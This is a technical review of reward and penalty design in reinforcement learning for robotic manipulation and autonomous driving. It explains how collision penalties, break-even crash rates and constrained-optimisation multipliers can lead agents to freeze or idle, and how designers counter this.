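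On one connector, the arm succeeded in 15 of 20 attempts with neither penalty, 18 with only the penalty for pushing against high force, and 19 with both. With only the penalty for opposing the controller, it succeeded in 12, and its successful attempts took about twice as many steps. Twenty attempts are too few to establish the smaller differences, but the slow attempts suggest that a contact penalty that targets only wasted effort can still make a policy hesitant. Wang and colleagues warn that peak forces measured over all attempts can favour policies that "barely touch the task", while figures for successful attempts alone can hide failures with long contact. They therefore also added up the sideways force and the torque over the whole of every attempt, including failures.

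### Whether a contact should end the episode

Breaking the fragile block ended the episode, and the hand learned to avoid the block. *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation* (Hao, 2026) reports the opposite outcome for a simulated arm that had to reach a goal behind two pillars it could not sense. In preliminary runs, a collision ended the episode, and a policy without a penalty for approaching the pillars ended up colliding in every episode.

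Hao does not explain this collapse, but the reward in the main experiments suggests a cause. At every step it subtracts the distance to the goal in metres plus 0.05. An arm that waits 0.3 metres from its goal loses 0.35 per step. With a discount factor of $\gamma$ and $n$ steps remaining, a collision that ends the episode scores higher than waiting if its penalty is below

$$0.35 \times \frac{1 - \gamma^n}{1 - \gamma}.$$

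For 100 steps and a discount factor of 0.99, that is about 22. The collision penalty in the main experiments was 0.2. If the preliminary runs used similar numbers, crashing would have ended the losses for a much smaller penalty, just as falling did for the simulated walker when its survival bonus was too small. Reaching the goal would still have scored higher than crashing, because it takes roughly ten steps at full speed and earns a bonus of 5.

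The fragile-block task has no penalty for waiting, so ending the episode early avoids no further penalties, and the −0.5 only lowers the learner's return. Whether ending episodes at a contact leads to idling or crashing therefore depends on the penalties the learner would have received in the remaining steps.

Hao then let the arm pass through the pillars at a penalty of 0.2 per step. Training no longer collapsed, but the arm passed the pillars with an average clearance of only 9.6 millimetres. Raising the penalty to 5 barely changed the clearance, and raising it to 10 increased the average to only 17.3 millimetres. A collision penalty is the same at every distance outside the pillar, so it does not reward extra clearance.

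A penalty that began 8 centimetres from each pillar increased the clearance to 47.9 millimetres and lengthened the path by about 19%. When Hao increased the pillars' radius from 3 to 5.5 centimetres, the arm still reached its goal without a collision in 89% of episodes, compared with about 10% without this penalty. But doubling the penalty's weight stopped three of ten runs from learning to reach the goal.

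Ending the episode at a hard contact is less risky once the robot can already do the task. In *ClutterDexGrasp*, Chen, Yan and colleagues (2025) first trained a simulated hand to grasp objects from a pile, then began ending episodes when a fingertip pressed too hard. The limit started at 200 of the simulator's force units and fell to 50 in steps of 5, each taken after the hand had sustained a high enough success rate. With this stage, average peak force was 43 units instead of 81, and the success rate was 87.0% instead of 88.9%.

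Another option is to end episodes only for contact that the task does not need. *A Minimalist Retargeting-Guided Reinforcement Learning Recipe for Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) ends an episode when a fingertip presses on the table with more than 10 newtons, because the motors of the real hand cannot give way under an outside force. The rule does not limit the force between the fingers and the object, so the hand can avoid pressing hard on the table and still do its task.

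## Collision penalties in driving

Like a robot hand, a car can avoid every collision by not moving, but it has to meet a far stricter safety standard, because a car that crashes on one trip in a hundred is useless. Making crashes rarer than that takes a very large collision penalty, and under such a penalty a learner that still crashes often gets the most reward by staying parked.

### The break-even crash rate

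Suppose that a finished trip earns $R$, a crash costs $C$, and parking earns nothing. If the car crashes on a fraction $p$ of its trips, driving scores higher than parking when

$$(1-p)R - pC > 0, \quad\text{which is the same as}\quad p < \frac{R}{R+C}.$$

Let $R$ be 1. A beginner that crashes on 80% of its trips earns $0.2 - 0.8C$ per trip on average, so it does better to park once $C$ exceeds 0.25. A designer who will tolerate at most one crash in 1,000 trips needs a penalty of 999 for the finished car, which is about 4,000 times that threshold. Under that penalty, the beginner loses about 799 per trip on average.

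With a penalty of 999, parking is the global optimum unless some driving policy crashes less than once in 1,000 trips, in which case parking is only a local optimum.

Discounting makes parking more attractive because a crash comes sooner than an arrival. If the car crashes halfway through a 200-step trip, the penalty arrives 100 steps before the reward would have. With a discount factor of 0.99, the reward's weight relative to the penalty falls to 37%, and the beginner prefers parking once $C$ exceeds 0.09.

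### What a cost for delay changes

Many designers also penalise a car for not moving. If parking costs $D$ over the episode, driving scores higher when

$$p < \frac{R+D}{R+C}.$$

With $D = 0.5$, driving scores higher than parking for the beginner as long as $C$ is below 0.875, up from 0.25. But if the collision penalty is 999, $D$ would have to exceed 799 to get the beginner moving, and driving would then score higher than parking even for a car that crashes on most of its trips.

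A crash still scores $R + C$ less than an arrival, so the learner still has an incentive to drive more safely, but it no longer has one to refuse a trip that is too dangerous, as people sometimes do in severe weather. $D$ also should not be larger than $C$. Otherwise, a car that can't yet drive scores higher by crashing at once than by parking, which may be what happened to the arm in Hao's preliminary runs.

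*Does Knowledge About Perceptual Uncertainty Help an Agent in Automated Driving?* (2025) uses typical rewards for a task in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. A car earns 100 for finishing a straight drive of 150 metres and loses 50 for a collision. It also loses 50, and the episode ends, if it covers less than 3 metres in 500 steps. Without discounting, and ignoring the smaller rewards for speed and time, this penalty for staying parked raises the break-even crash rate, at which driving and staying parked earn the same, from 67% to 100%. With a discount factor of 0.99, a penalty of 50 after 500 steps would shrink to about 0.3 and would hardly change the break-even rate.

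*Salience-Invariant Consistent Policy Learning for Generalization in Visual Reinforcement Learning* (2025) sets both penalties at 100. The parking penalty applies to a car slower than 0.02 metres per second after the first 10 seconds, so a car can avoid it by creeping. At each step the car also earns 0.05 times its speed along the highway and loses the size of its steering command, which ranges from −1 to 1. This loss works as an effort penalty. Random steering loses 0.5 per step on average, so an untrained car has to exceed 10 metres per second to earn a net reward from these two terms.

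### What published rewards ask of a car

Knox and colleagues applied the same kind of calculation to published reward functions. They reviewed 19 publications on reinforcement learning for driving and studied ten in detail, nine of which gave enough information for the calculation. For each reward function, they compared three outcomes: the car stays parked, it drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination, or it arrives.

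Almost anyone would rather leave a car parked than send it to a certain crash, but seven of the nine reward functions scored the crash higher. This can easily happen when a function rewards progress, because a car that crashes halfway has already earned about half of the progress reward. If that exceeds the collision penalty, the crash scores higher than parking.

The other two reward functions ranked the drives correctly, so Knox and colleagues asked how much risk they accept. They calculated the success rate $q$ at which driving and parking score the same, and converted it into a distance:

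$$\text{kilometres per collision} = \left(\frac{q}{1-q} + \frac{1}{2}\right) \times \text{length of the trip}.$$

The fraction is the number of successful trips per crash, and the half accounts for the distance driven before the crash. When parking scores zero, the fraction equals $C/R$, so with a penalty of 999, $R = 1$ and trips of 10 km, driving breaks even with parking at one crash every 9,995 km.

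Even the strictest of the nine reward functions would accept a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as drunk American drivers aged 16 or 17, based on a rough estimate of those drivers' crash rate. One of the nine came from a paper about a racing game, so real-world standards don't fit it. The calculation also leaves out discounting, though nearly all the papers used it in training.

One objection to a realistic collision penalty is that the learner would correctly learn that it is not yet safe enough to drive, and so would stop moving. Knox and colleagues answer that a designer can start from a policy that already drives well, or help the learner with explicit, temporary changes to the reward. They also point out that no fixed penalty suits a whole training run, because how well the car currently drives determines whether the penalty discourages collisions or driving itself.

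They therefore propose setting the true collision weight to match the risk people would accept on real roads. Training would start with a much smaller weight and raise it to the true value as the car improves. For a trip worth 1, the table gives the largest penalty at which driving is still at least as good as parking. The last row corresponds to the American average of one police-reported crash every 800,000 km, quoted by Cornelisse, Pandya and colleagues (2025) in *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play*.

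| Crashes per trip | Largest penalty | Kilometres per crash on 10 km trips |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.25 | 7.5 |
| 50% | 1 | 15 |
| 10% | 9 | 95 |
| 1% | 99 | 995 |
| 0.1% | 999 | 9,995 |
| 1 in 80,000 | about 80,000 | about 800,000 |

Because the temporary weights disappear, the final reward has the same best policy as if training had used the true weight throughout. The learner isn't guaranteed to learn that policy, however. If its crash rate stops falling at 1 in 1,000 while the weight rises towards 80,000, parking becomes the better policy again. By the standard that Knox and colleagues propose, parking is then the right outcome, because a car that crashes that often should not be on the road.

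### Cars that learned to stop

Designers of driving rewards knew early on that a car might learn not to move. Makantasis, Kontorinaki and Nikolos (2019), in *Deep Reinforcement-Learning-Based Driving Policy for Autonomous Road Vehicles*, trained a car to drive on a three-lane motorway with a reward made entirely of penalties. The largest was 20 for a collision, and the car also lost 0.5 times the square of the gap between its speed and the desired speed. They warn that giving the speed penalty too little weight would make the car crawl, or even keep it "immobilized".

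The chosen weight penalised standing still heavily. If the desired speed were 20 metres per second, a stationary car would lose 200 in reward per one-second step, as much as for ten collisions. With a weight of 0.001, it would lose 0.4 per step, so standing still for 50 seconds would be penalised as much as one collision. The other cars' safety systems stayed on in the simulation, so those cars were unlikely to hit a stationary car.

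*DriveVLM-RL* (2026) compares a dozen rewards in CARLA, in traffic that includes pedestrians and cyclists, with three training runs for each reward. The simplest reward is −1 for a collision and 0 otherwise, so no policy can score higher than one that keeps the car parked. The table shows results during training for this reward and five others.

| Reward | Distance per episode | Routes completed | Episodes with a collision | Collisions per km |
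|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 for a collision, otherwise 0 | 14 m | 0.26 | 8% | 131 |
| Reward when the scene matches a text description | 53 m | 0.51 | 2% | 43 |
| Penalty when the scene resembles a described danger | 111 m | 0.72 | 6% | 61 |
| Progress, arrival and overtaking, minus collisions and leaving the road | 67 m | 0.75 | 40% | 35 |
| Speed, lane position and smooth steering, minus collisions | 561 m | 2.28 | 29% | 2.7 |
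| The paper's own method | 1,347 m | 3.97 | 19% | 1.6 |

The cars that hardly went anywhere had the lowest collision rate per episode but the highest per kilometre. A designer who chose a policy by the per-episode rate would pick one of the first three.

*DriveVLM-RL* attributes the 14 metres to a car that learned to suppress movement. But that car averaged 15.2 km/h, a speed at which it would cover 14 metres in less than four seconds. This reward doesn't penalise leaving the lane, but episodes also end when the car strays more than 3 metres from the lane's centre, so some of the short distances may come from cars that drove off the lane. The second row has the clearest case of a car that stopped, with an average speed of 1.5 km/h.

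The paper also describes the car in the fourth row as nearly stalled. But the car averaged 18.7 km/h and collided in 40% of its episodes, so it may have travelled a short distance mainly because it kept crashing.

*DriveMind* (2025) also reports that a collision penalty alone produced no meaningful motion with either of two learning algorithms. This is the expected result when staying parked maximizes the reward.

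Whether standing still is safe also depends on the other cars. *CaRL* (Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues, 2025) discusses an earlier system that learned to drive with penalties only for collisions and for leaving the road. According to the paper, the system moved because it also learned by imitating human drivers, and because the traffic replayed recorded journeys without reacting, so other cars would hit it if it stood still. If the traffic brakes for a stationary car, the same reward makes standing still the best policy.

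### Additive rewards and route completion

A reward for good driving can also encourage a car to stay parked if the car can earn it without moving. Jaeger and colleagues studied the reward from Roach, an earlier driving system for CARLA. This reward adds up terms for matching a desired speed, position and orientation. A car stopped straight in its lane gets the position and orientation terms in full.

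At a red light the desired speed is zero, so a waiting car also earns the speed reward. Lights in CARLA are often red for a long time and green only briefly. After about 2 million steps, a car had learned to wait at green lights for the next red one, since driving on would risk a collision. In many training runs the car later stopped doing this, but a fully trained car still slowed from 4 to 3 metres per second when approaching a green light.

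Jaeger and colleagues replaced the sum with a reward for a single achievement, the percentage of the route that the car completes:

$$r_t = RC_t \prod_i p_{i,t} - T.$$

$RC_t$ is the percentage of the route completed during the step. Each factor $p_{i,t}$ lies between 0 and 1 and falls when the car speeds, drives uncomfortably or comes too close to a collision. Hitting something or running a red light ends the episode and sets $T$ to 1. Otherwise $T$ is 0.

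A stationary car completes none of the route, so it earns nothing however well it is positioned. Multiplying by the factors can reduce the reward for a clumsy movement to zero, but only $T$ can make it negative. Jaeger and colleagues kept $T$ small so that the car would not be worse off for starting to drive. A whole route is worth 100 points. Without discounting or other infractions, a car that crashes on every trip scores higher than a parked one if it covers more than 1% of the route, or 10 metres on the 1 km training routes.

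They trained with both rewards and two mini-batch sizes. The mini-batch size is the number of steps the algorithm averages over for each update. The driving score, from 0 to 100, is route completion multiplied by a penalty for each infraction. Each figure is an average over five training runs.

| Reward | Score with mini-batches of 256 | Score with mini-batches of 1,024 |
|---|---|---|
| Roach (sum of terms) | 34 | 2 |
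| CaRL (route completion) | 21 | 38 |

With the larger mini-batches, the car trained with the Roach reward stood still on many routes. Jaeger and colleagues suggest that averaging over more steps removes randomness that would otherwise help the learner escape a local optimum. But the larger mini-batches also meant about a quarter as many updates from the same amount of data. By the end of training the car had begun to accelerate but could not yet steer, so it may have needed more training. Fewer updates did not hurt training with the route-completion reward, which suggests that the Roach reward was at least part of the problem.

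CaRL scored 64 after training on 300 million steps of experience with still larger mini-batches, compared with 22 for Roach in its designers' configuration. CaRL also had about a seventh as many collisions with vehicles, though it had trained on 30 times as much data. A hand-written planner with inside information about the test scenarios scored 73.

CaRL's reward would fail Knox and colleagues' first test, because a crash halfway earns 49 points and parking earns none. The main incentive to avoid a crash is that the car would lose the points for the rest of the route, but discounting weakens this incentive. At CaRL's average speed of 16.4 km/h, a car on a 1 km route earns about 0.046 points per step. With ten steps per second and a discount factor of 0.99, all future points are worth about 4.6 now, so a crash loses about 5.6 points, including the 1-point penalty. Waiting ten seconds for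 a gap in the traffic loses about 2.9. On these figures, pulling out at once scores higher than waiting unless the chance of a crash is above about 52%. A separate rule discourages such gambles by halving the reward for the next 500 steps whenever a forecast predicts a collision within a second.

Additive rewards don't always stop a car from moving. For nuPlan, a simulator built from recorded traffic, Jaeger and colleagues trained a second version with the reward terms added in the benchmark's proportions. It scored 93.1 in reactive traffic, compared with 90.6 for the multiplied version, though it also had twice as much training data. Cars in nuPlan start at the speed of the human driver in the recording, so they can't avoid driving, and replayed traffic may hit a car that stops. In preliminary CARLA experiments, the same additive reward worsened performance because the cars got stuck not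 driving.

### Pessimistic critics

Cornelisse and colleagues explain how frequent penalties can teach a car to stop through their effect on the critic. They train by self-play, in which one policy controls all the cars in a scene. Each car has nine seconds to reach a goal taken from a recorded human journey. It receives a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and a penalty of 0.75 for each collision and each time it leaves the road.

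The algorithm compares the result of each action with the critic's prediction. The difference is called the advantage, and training makes actions with a negative advantage less likely. A car that acts at random hits a road edge or another car much more often than it reaches its goal, so most advantages are negative and the critic's predictions become too low. The actions that led to penalties, especially strong acceleration, become less likely, and the cars can end up frozen on the road.

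A low prediction makes every result look better by comparison, so it would not favour standing still on its own. But strong acceleration leads to more collisions than the critic predicts and braking leads to fewer, so each update shifts the policy from accelerating to braking. As the cars slow down, they reach fewer goals, and the critic gets fewer examples in which moving led to a reward.

Cornelisse and colleagues recommend an entropy bonus large enough for the cars to experience enough successes early on. Optimistic planning, which found how to swing the pendulum up despite action penalties, needs a learned model of the world. Few driving researchers use one. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Delavari, Khanzada and Kwon, 2025) covers about 100 papers that use CARLA, and more than 80% of the studies rely on methods without such a model.

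### What happens after a collision

How the simulator handles crashed cars also affects whether an agent early in training has an incentive to drive. Cornelisse and colleagues describe three options in GPUDrive, the simulator they used.

| Rule | What happens to the car | Effect on a beginner | Drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore | It keeps driving, normally with a penalty | It can collect several penalties before its first success | The critic may become pessimistic, and the car spends time in situations of no use to it |
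| Remove | It disappears, with no penalty | A failed attempt scores 0, the same as parking | Frequent restarts slow the simulation, and some situations are hard to reach |
| Stop | It stays where it crashed | It loses its chance of reaching the goal | Other cars have to learn to drive around it |

Removing the car after a crash without a penalty keeps an untrained agent from learning to stay parked, because driving can never score less than parking. One lucky arrival is then enough to make the actions that led to it more likely. But a trip with a 99% chance of a crash also scores better on average than staying parked.

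Cornelisse and colleagues don't report a direct comparison of the three options. They chose to ignore collisions but penalise them, the option most likely to produce pessimism, and their cars still learned to drive. In 10,000 scenes not used in training, 99.81% of cars reached their goals, 0.44% collided and 0.31% left the road. Excluding the many cars that started right next to their goals, the figures are 99.40%, 0.5% and 0.6%.

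The entropy bonus probably didn't keep the cars moving, because its weight was only 0.0001, a hundredth of CaRL's. The small maps are a more likely reason. Cornelisse and colleagues consider it inevitable that some cars will reach their destinations by accident on these maps, and these arrivals give the critic early evidence that moving can lead to reward.

The reward was also lenient enough that a car that reached its goal after one collision still earned 0.25, more than a parked car did. The trained cars crashed about once every 30 minutes, far more often than people do.

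Later simulators use the other two rules, with changes. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) stops a car where it crashed, left the road or ran a red light, and the stopped cars become obstacles for the rest. *SceneFactory* (2026) removes a car that crashes but also penalizes it 6 points, which brings back the incentive to stay parked. To keep the policy from learning to "stop and wait", the reward also subtracts 0.05 at every step in which a car is slower than 1 metre per second.

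By itself, that idle penalty would reach 6 points after 120 steps, and a car that would otherwise stand still for longer would score higher by crashing. But cars also earn a reward for good lane position at every step, with a weight of 0.08, so a car parked straight in its lane may gain more from its position than it loses by idling.

### Telling the policy how much a collision costs

A designer can train a single policy on many collision weights and include the current weight in its observations. GigaFlow, a large self-play system from 2025, made this approach prominent. Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen used it in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) to train cars on a map of Tartu, Estonia, where they hope to use the policy on a real vehicle.

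Each simulated car has a randomly drawn collision weight $C$ between 0 and 1, and a separate weight for hitting the road border. A collision at $v$ metres per second incurs a penalty of $C(1 + 0.1v)$, and reaching a waypoint gives a reward of 0.25. If $C$ is 0.5 or more, the collision also ends the car's episode.

The purpose is to fill the roads with both careful and reckless drivers, so that the policy learns to deal with each. Varying the weight may also prevent freezing, though the study does not test this. At 5 metres per second, a car with a weight of 1 should try for a single waypoint only if the crash risk is below 14%. For a car with a weight of 0.1, the threshold is 62%. The reckless cars therefore have an incentive to keep driving while they are still bad at it. All the cars share one network, so the careful ones can benefit from what the reckless ones learn.

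The trained cars responded to their weights. In 49% of collisions, at least one of the two cars had a weight below 0.1, compared with about 19% if the weight made no difference. Cars with very low border weights left the road more often, but increasing the weight above 0.25 made no difference.

Randomised weights can increase the amount of training needed. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) notes that GigaFlow trained for ten days on 1.6 billion km of simulated driving, and that designers still have to search for a good range of weights. Jaeger and colleagues suspect that learning many driving styles at once requires more data. GigaFlow needed about a trillion steps to reach 93.8 on nuPlan, while their additive version reached 93.1 with a billion. But GigaFlow simulates so much faster that both needed a similar amount of computing in total.

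Although the Tartu cars were given the weights, they got stuck in 17% of scenarios when Sisask and colleagues tested them on unfamiliar maps in CARLA. Some met an oncoming car while overtaking, and both cars braked and waited for each other. Others stopped in the middle of a tight turn that they had room to complete, perhaps because the Tartu map has few such turns. GigaFlow, which trained on CARLA's maps with a similar reward, never got stuck on the same routes.

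The tests used the highest weight for every term, including collisions. The policy takes the weights as an input, so repeating the stuck scenarios with a lower collision weight would be an easy way to test whether excessive caution was the cause.

Cars can still wait too long even after very long training. *CounterPlay* (2026) started from a policy trained for 100 billion steps of self-play, which still failed some scenarios because it yielded badly or ran out of time. Another billion steps of ordinary training changed its score by less than half a point in the scenarios with the most interaction between cars. The paper's method, which goes back to the moments before a failure and learns from alternatives, scored 7.9 points higher than ordinary training in those scenarios.

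## Safety limits and weights that adjust themselves

A collision weight that makes a trained driving agent safe keeps an untrained one parked. In constrained reinforcement learning, the designer sets a limit on cost instead of a weight, and the algorithm adjusts the weight during training until the agent meets the limit. The designer doesn't have to guess the weight, but the adjustment can itself stop an agent from moving.

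### From a limit to a weight

The method keeps costs separate from the task reward. If $J(\pi)$ is the expected task return of a policy $\pi$ and $J_C(\pi)$ is its expected total cost, the problem is

$$\max_\pi J(\pi) \quad\text{subject to}\quad J_C(\pi) \le d.$$

Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking safe exploration in deep reinforcement learning*, proposed this as the standard way to study safe exploration. They also released Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks in which robots move among hazards and incur a cost for touching them. Researchers usually set $d$ to 25 for an episode of 1,000 steps.

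Most algorithms turn the limit into a penalty weight $\lambda$, called a Lagrange multiplier. The policy learns from the reward $r - \lambda c$, and after each batch of episodes the algorithm updates the weight:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\bigl(0,\ \lambda + \eta\,(J_C - d)\bigr).$$

The step size $\eta$ sets how fast the weight changes. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) describes $\lambda$ as the "price" of breaking the limit. The weight rises while the agent's cost is above $d$ and falls while it is below.

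Suppose the limit is 25 and $\eta$ is 0.001. An untrained robot that moves earns 5 points per episode and incurs a cost of 85. A competent robot would earn 20 points at a cost of 20, which is within the limit. An idle robot earns nothing and incurs no cost. The table gives each policy's return minus $\lambda$ times its cost, assuming that the untrained robot keeps moving for 20 updates and then stops.

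| Point in training | $\lambda$ | Untrained | Competent | Idle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 5 | 20 | 0 |
| After 1 update | 0.06 | −0.1 | 18.8 | 0 |
| After 20 updates | 1.2 | −97 | −4 | 0 |
| After 8 more updates, idling | 1.0 | −80 | 0 | 0 |
| After 46 updates of idling | 0.05 | 0.75 | 19 | 0 |

After one update, idling scores higher than clumsy movement, but it is only a local optimum because the competent policy would still score 18.8. After 20 updates, idling also scores higher than the competent policy, even though the competent policy satisfies the limit. The multiplier may have temporarily made idling the global optimum.

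Idling then lowers the weight, but slowly. Each unsafe update added 0.06, while each idle update subtracts only 0.025, because a cost of zero is 25 below the limit. By the time moving is worthwhile again, the policy may have lost the exploration noise it needs to start moving.

A stricter limit slows the recovery further. With a limit of 1, the same 20 updates would raise $\lambda$ to 1.68, and the agent would have to idle for 1,680 updates to bring it back to zero. With a limit of zero, $\lambda$ would never fall, because costs are never negative and so $J_C - d$ can't be either.

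Many implementations apply the update through Adam, an optimiser that rescales each step. *Vision--Language Signals in Constrained RL* (2026) points out that the first step is then the same size whether the agent exceeds the limit by a little or a lot. Adam does not help when the limit is zero, because the average of upward steps is also upward.

A policy that earns reward without incurring any penalty scores higher than standing still, whatever the weight. But if even a skilled robot that earns 20 points per episode touches a hazard once in ten episodes, a weight above 200 makes its average score lower than that of standing still. Under a limit of zero, standing still is then the correct answer, because the designer has ruled out every policy that ever touches a hazard.

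The update's mathematical guarantee does not exclude freezing. Each update raises $\lambda$ by at least $\eta(J_C - d)$, so over $K$ updates

$$\text{average excess cost} \le \frac{\lambda_K - \lambda_0}{\eta K}.$$

*Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination* (2026) proves that, for its own algorithm, the long-run average cost meets the limit if the weight grows more slowly than the number of updates. An idle agent meets the limit too. The paper also constructs a one-step problem in which the weight grows forever while the agent stays unsafe, because its cost model can't detect the unsafe action and so gives the agent no direction in which to improve.

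Some limits do penalise standing still. In one task from the CRAX benchmark, a six-legged robot has to walk while keeping certain feet off the ground, and each of those feet incurs a cost whenever it touches the ground. A robot standing normally would incur that cost at every time step.

### Strict limits in benchmarks

In *SB-TRPO*, Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025) tested ten existing methods with a limit of zero on Safety-Gymnasium, the successor to Safety Gym. The table shows some of their results for Point Goal, in which a simple robot drives to a goal among hazards and fragile vases. Each figure averages five training runs.

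| Method | How it handles cost | Reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUP | Multiplier, with a separate correction step | 7.2 | 110 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | Multiplier | 2.8 | 42 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | Multiplier | 0.11 | 17 |
| RCPO | Multiplier | 0.00 | 12 |
| CPPO-PID | Multiplier with damping | −2.3 | 17 |
| CPO | Updates that only reduce cost while over the limit | −1.5 | 9.3 |
| SB-TRPO | Updates that reduce cost and seek reward together | 2.4 | 18 |

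Several methods ended with almost no reward, but their robots were moving. The task rewards a robot for getting closer to the goal and for reaching it, so a motionless robot would score zero and normally incur no cost. The robots trained with CPO and CPPO-PID scored below zero and incurred costs, because they moved away from the goal and touched hazards.

In videos of a related task with a car, the cars trained with CPO kept away from the area that contained the goal and the hazards. In a swimming task with a speed limit, agents trained with CPO sometimes swam backwards or stayed in place. Strict limits therefore tend to make agents avoid the task, sometimes by standing still.

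Wagner and colleagues use a two-state example to explain how CPO learns avoidance. From the first state, the agent can enter the second, where one action is unsafe and the other is safe and rewarded. The best policy enters and takes the safe action. An untrained agent sometimes picks the unsafe action after entering, so entering raises its expected cost. CPO reduces cost as fast as it can, and no update makes entering more likely. The agent learns to stay out before it has learned what to do inside, as the robot hand did with the fragile block.

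Wagner and colleagues' method, SB-TRPO, requires each update to achieve only 75% of the largest cost reduction available, which leaves room to increase reward. It earned far more reward than TRPO-Lagrangian at about the same average cost. However, it completed 68% of episodes without any violation, compared with 79% for TRPO-Lagrangian, so it was less safe by the zero-violation standard that a cost limit of zero implies.

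They also repeated four of the methods with a limit of 15, this time counting reward only from episodes without a violation. On Point Goal, RCPO's reward rose from about 0 to 1.0 and CPO's from −1.3 to 0.29, while their shares of violation-free episodes fell from 85% to 71% and from 86% to 69%, respectively. The strict limit was evidently part of the problem for these methods. But TRPO-Lagrangian did no better with the looser limit, so its problem must have had another cause.

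*Reinforcement Learning in a Safety-Embedded MDP with Trajectory Optimization* (2023) also lowered the limit from the usual 25 to zero and found that multiplier methods could not achieve a reasonable reward, which it attributed to unstable training. The method in *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) replaces its strict constraint with a tolerance of 0.1 to prevent "overly conservative policies".

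A return near zero can have causes unrelated to the limit. *Reachability-Aware Diffusion Policy Optimization* (2026) reports that a multiplier method collapsed to about zero return on an easier version of Point Goal, with the usual limit of 25, when the policy's learning rate was raised from 0.000005 to 0.0003. In another failure, the cost critic predicted a total cost of about −800, although the true total can't be negative. The policy then optimized for cost reductions that weren't real, and its return collapsed. Forcing the predictions to stay at or above zero prevents this.

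The usual limit of 25 leads to milder caution. *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026) compared seven safe learning methods on eight tasks at three levels of difficulty, with ten runs each. At the two harder levels, PPO-Lagrangian was the only method to meet the limit on every task, but it never earned the highest reward among the safe methods. P3O, which raises a cost penalty during training up to a fixed maximum, had the highest safe reward in 8 of the 24 combinations of task and difficulty, but it met the limit in only 71% of the 24.

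Ordinary training settings explain part of that lost reward. On a pushing task, limiting how far each update could change the policy raised PPO-Lagrangian's reward from between 25 and 34 to about 81. Tomilin and colleagues found that such settings affected reward much more than the safety-specific ones.

On the hardest version of a walking task with hazards along the path, policies trained under the safety limit from the start stayed far below it. Policies that first trained without a limit came closer to it and walked better. Training first without a limit failed on an arm-reaching task, where most methods then exceeded the limit. For PPO-Lagrangian, tightening the limit from 25 to 15 reduced reward much more than loosening it from 25 to 35 increased it.

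### Damping the multiplier

The standard update reacts late. It adds up past violations, so $\lambda$ keeps rising until the cost is back under the limit, by which time it is often too high. The agent becomes overcautious, the weight falls, and the cost rises again. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, recognised this as a familiar problem in control engineering, where a controller that responds only to accumulated error tends to overshoot. They added two terms:

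$$\lambda = \max\bigl(0,\ K_P\,\Delta + K_I\,I + K_D\,\partial\bigr).$$

Here $\Delta$ is the current cost minus the limit, $I$ is the running total of $\Delta$ (which can't fall below zero), and $\partial$ is the latest increase in cost, or zero if the cost fell. Setting $K_P$ and $K_D$ to zero gives the standard method.

In the example above, let $K_I$ be 0.001 and add $K_P = 0.01$. After 20 unsafe updates, $\lambda$ is 1.8. When the robot idles, $\Delta$ drops from 60 to −25 and $\lambda$ falls to 0.925 in a single update, low enough for the competent policy to score higher than idling again. The standard method needed more than eight updates for that. But the extra term also raises $\lambda$ faster while the robot is still clumsy. After the first update, $\lambda$ is 0.66, compared with 0.06 under the standard method, so the extra term could also stop the robot sooner.

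Stooke and colleagues tested the method in Safety Gym, including on a four-legged robot with 12 joints. With the standard method, a larger $K_I$ also removed the oscillations, but the robot earned less reward because the weight swung between extremes and interrupted its learning. Adding the proportional term damped the oscillations and kept returns high over a wide range of settings. The derivative term slowed the cost's approach to the limit and prevented it from overshooting.

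Their policy update also divides the combined objective by $1 + \lambda$ so that a large weight doesn't cause huge changes to the policy. The task reward's share of the objective is then $1/(1+\lambda)$, or a tenth at a weight of 9. If the weight can only rise, the agent eventually learns almost nothing from the task.

Later comparisons are mixed. In CRAX, on every easy task where either method exceeded the limit during training, the damped method exceeded it by less than PPO-Lagrangian did. At the middle difficulty level, its final policies met the limit in only half the tasks. *Saute RL* (2022) found no significant difference between the damped method and TRPO-Lagrangian, even after considerable tuning. In Wagner and colleagues' tests with a limit of zero, the damped method had one of the lowest rewards. Under that limit, its weight can fall when the cost falls, but the accumulated part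 of the weight still can't.

Damping therefore mainly prevents swings, and it reduces freezing only where swings caused it. Damping is still used, for example in *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Collision Avoidance* (2026). *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) generalises it with a controller that estimates and corrects for disturbances, and reports less oscillation.

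*Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces part of the instability to the optimization problem itself. For a fixed policy, the optimal multiplier is zero when the cost is below the limit and the largest allowed value when the cost is above it. The paper adds a quadratic term that makes the multiplier change gradually with the cost.

### A floor on task return

The roles of reward and cost can also be reversed. The designer sets a minimum task return, and the agent minimises effort among the policies that reach it:

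$$\min_\pi J_C(\pi) \quad\text{subject to}\quad J(\pi) \ge R_{\min}.$$

If the idle return is below $R_{\min}$, the idle policy breaks the constraint, however little effort it uses. The multiplier now applies to the task reward, so the incentive to do the task grows when the agent fails at it.

In *Value constrained model-free continuous control*, Bohez, Abdolmaleki and colleagues (2019) tested this on a simulated Minitaur, a small four-legged robot, on rough ground. The task reward was forward speed, and the cost was motor power plus a penalty when the legs hit the body. They compared the floor with fixed penalty weights, and capped the speed reward at the target speed in the fixed-weight runs. The table shows the average speed and the average cost in watts over four training runs.

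| Target speed (m/s) | Fixed weight of 0.003 | Fixed weight of 0.001 | Floor on speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 m/s, 36 W | 0.09 m/s, 104 W | 0.11 m/s, 127 W |
| 0.2 | 0 m/s, 46 W | 0.19 m/s, 210 W | 0.23 m/s, 107 W |
| 0.3 | 0 m/s, 50 W | 0.36 m/s, 155 W | 0.34 m/s, 90 W |
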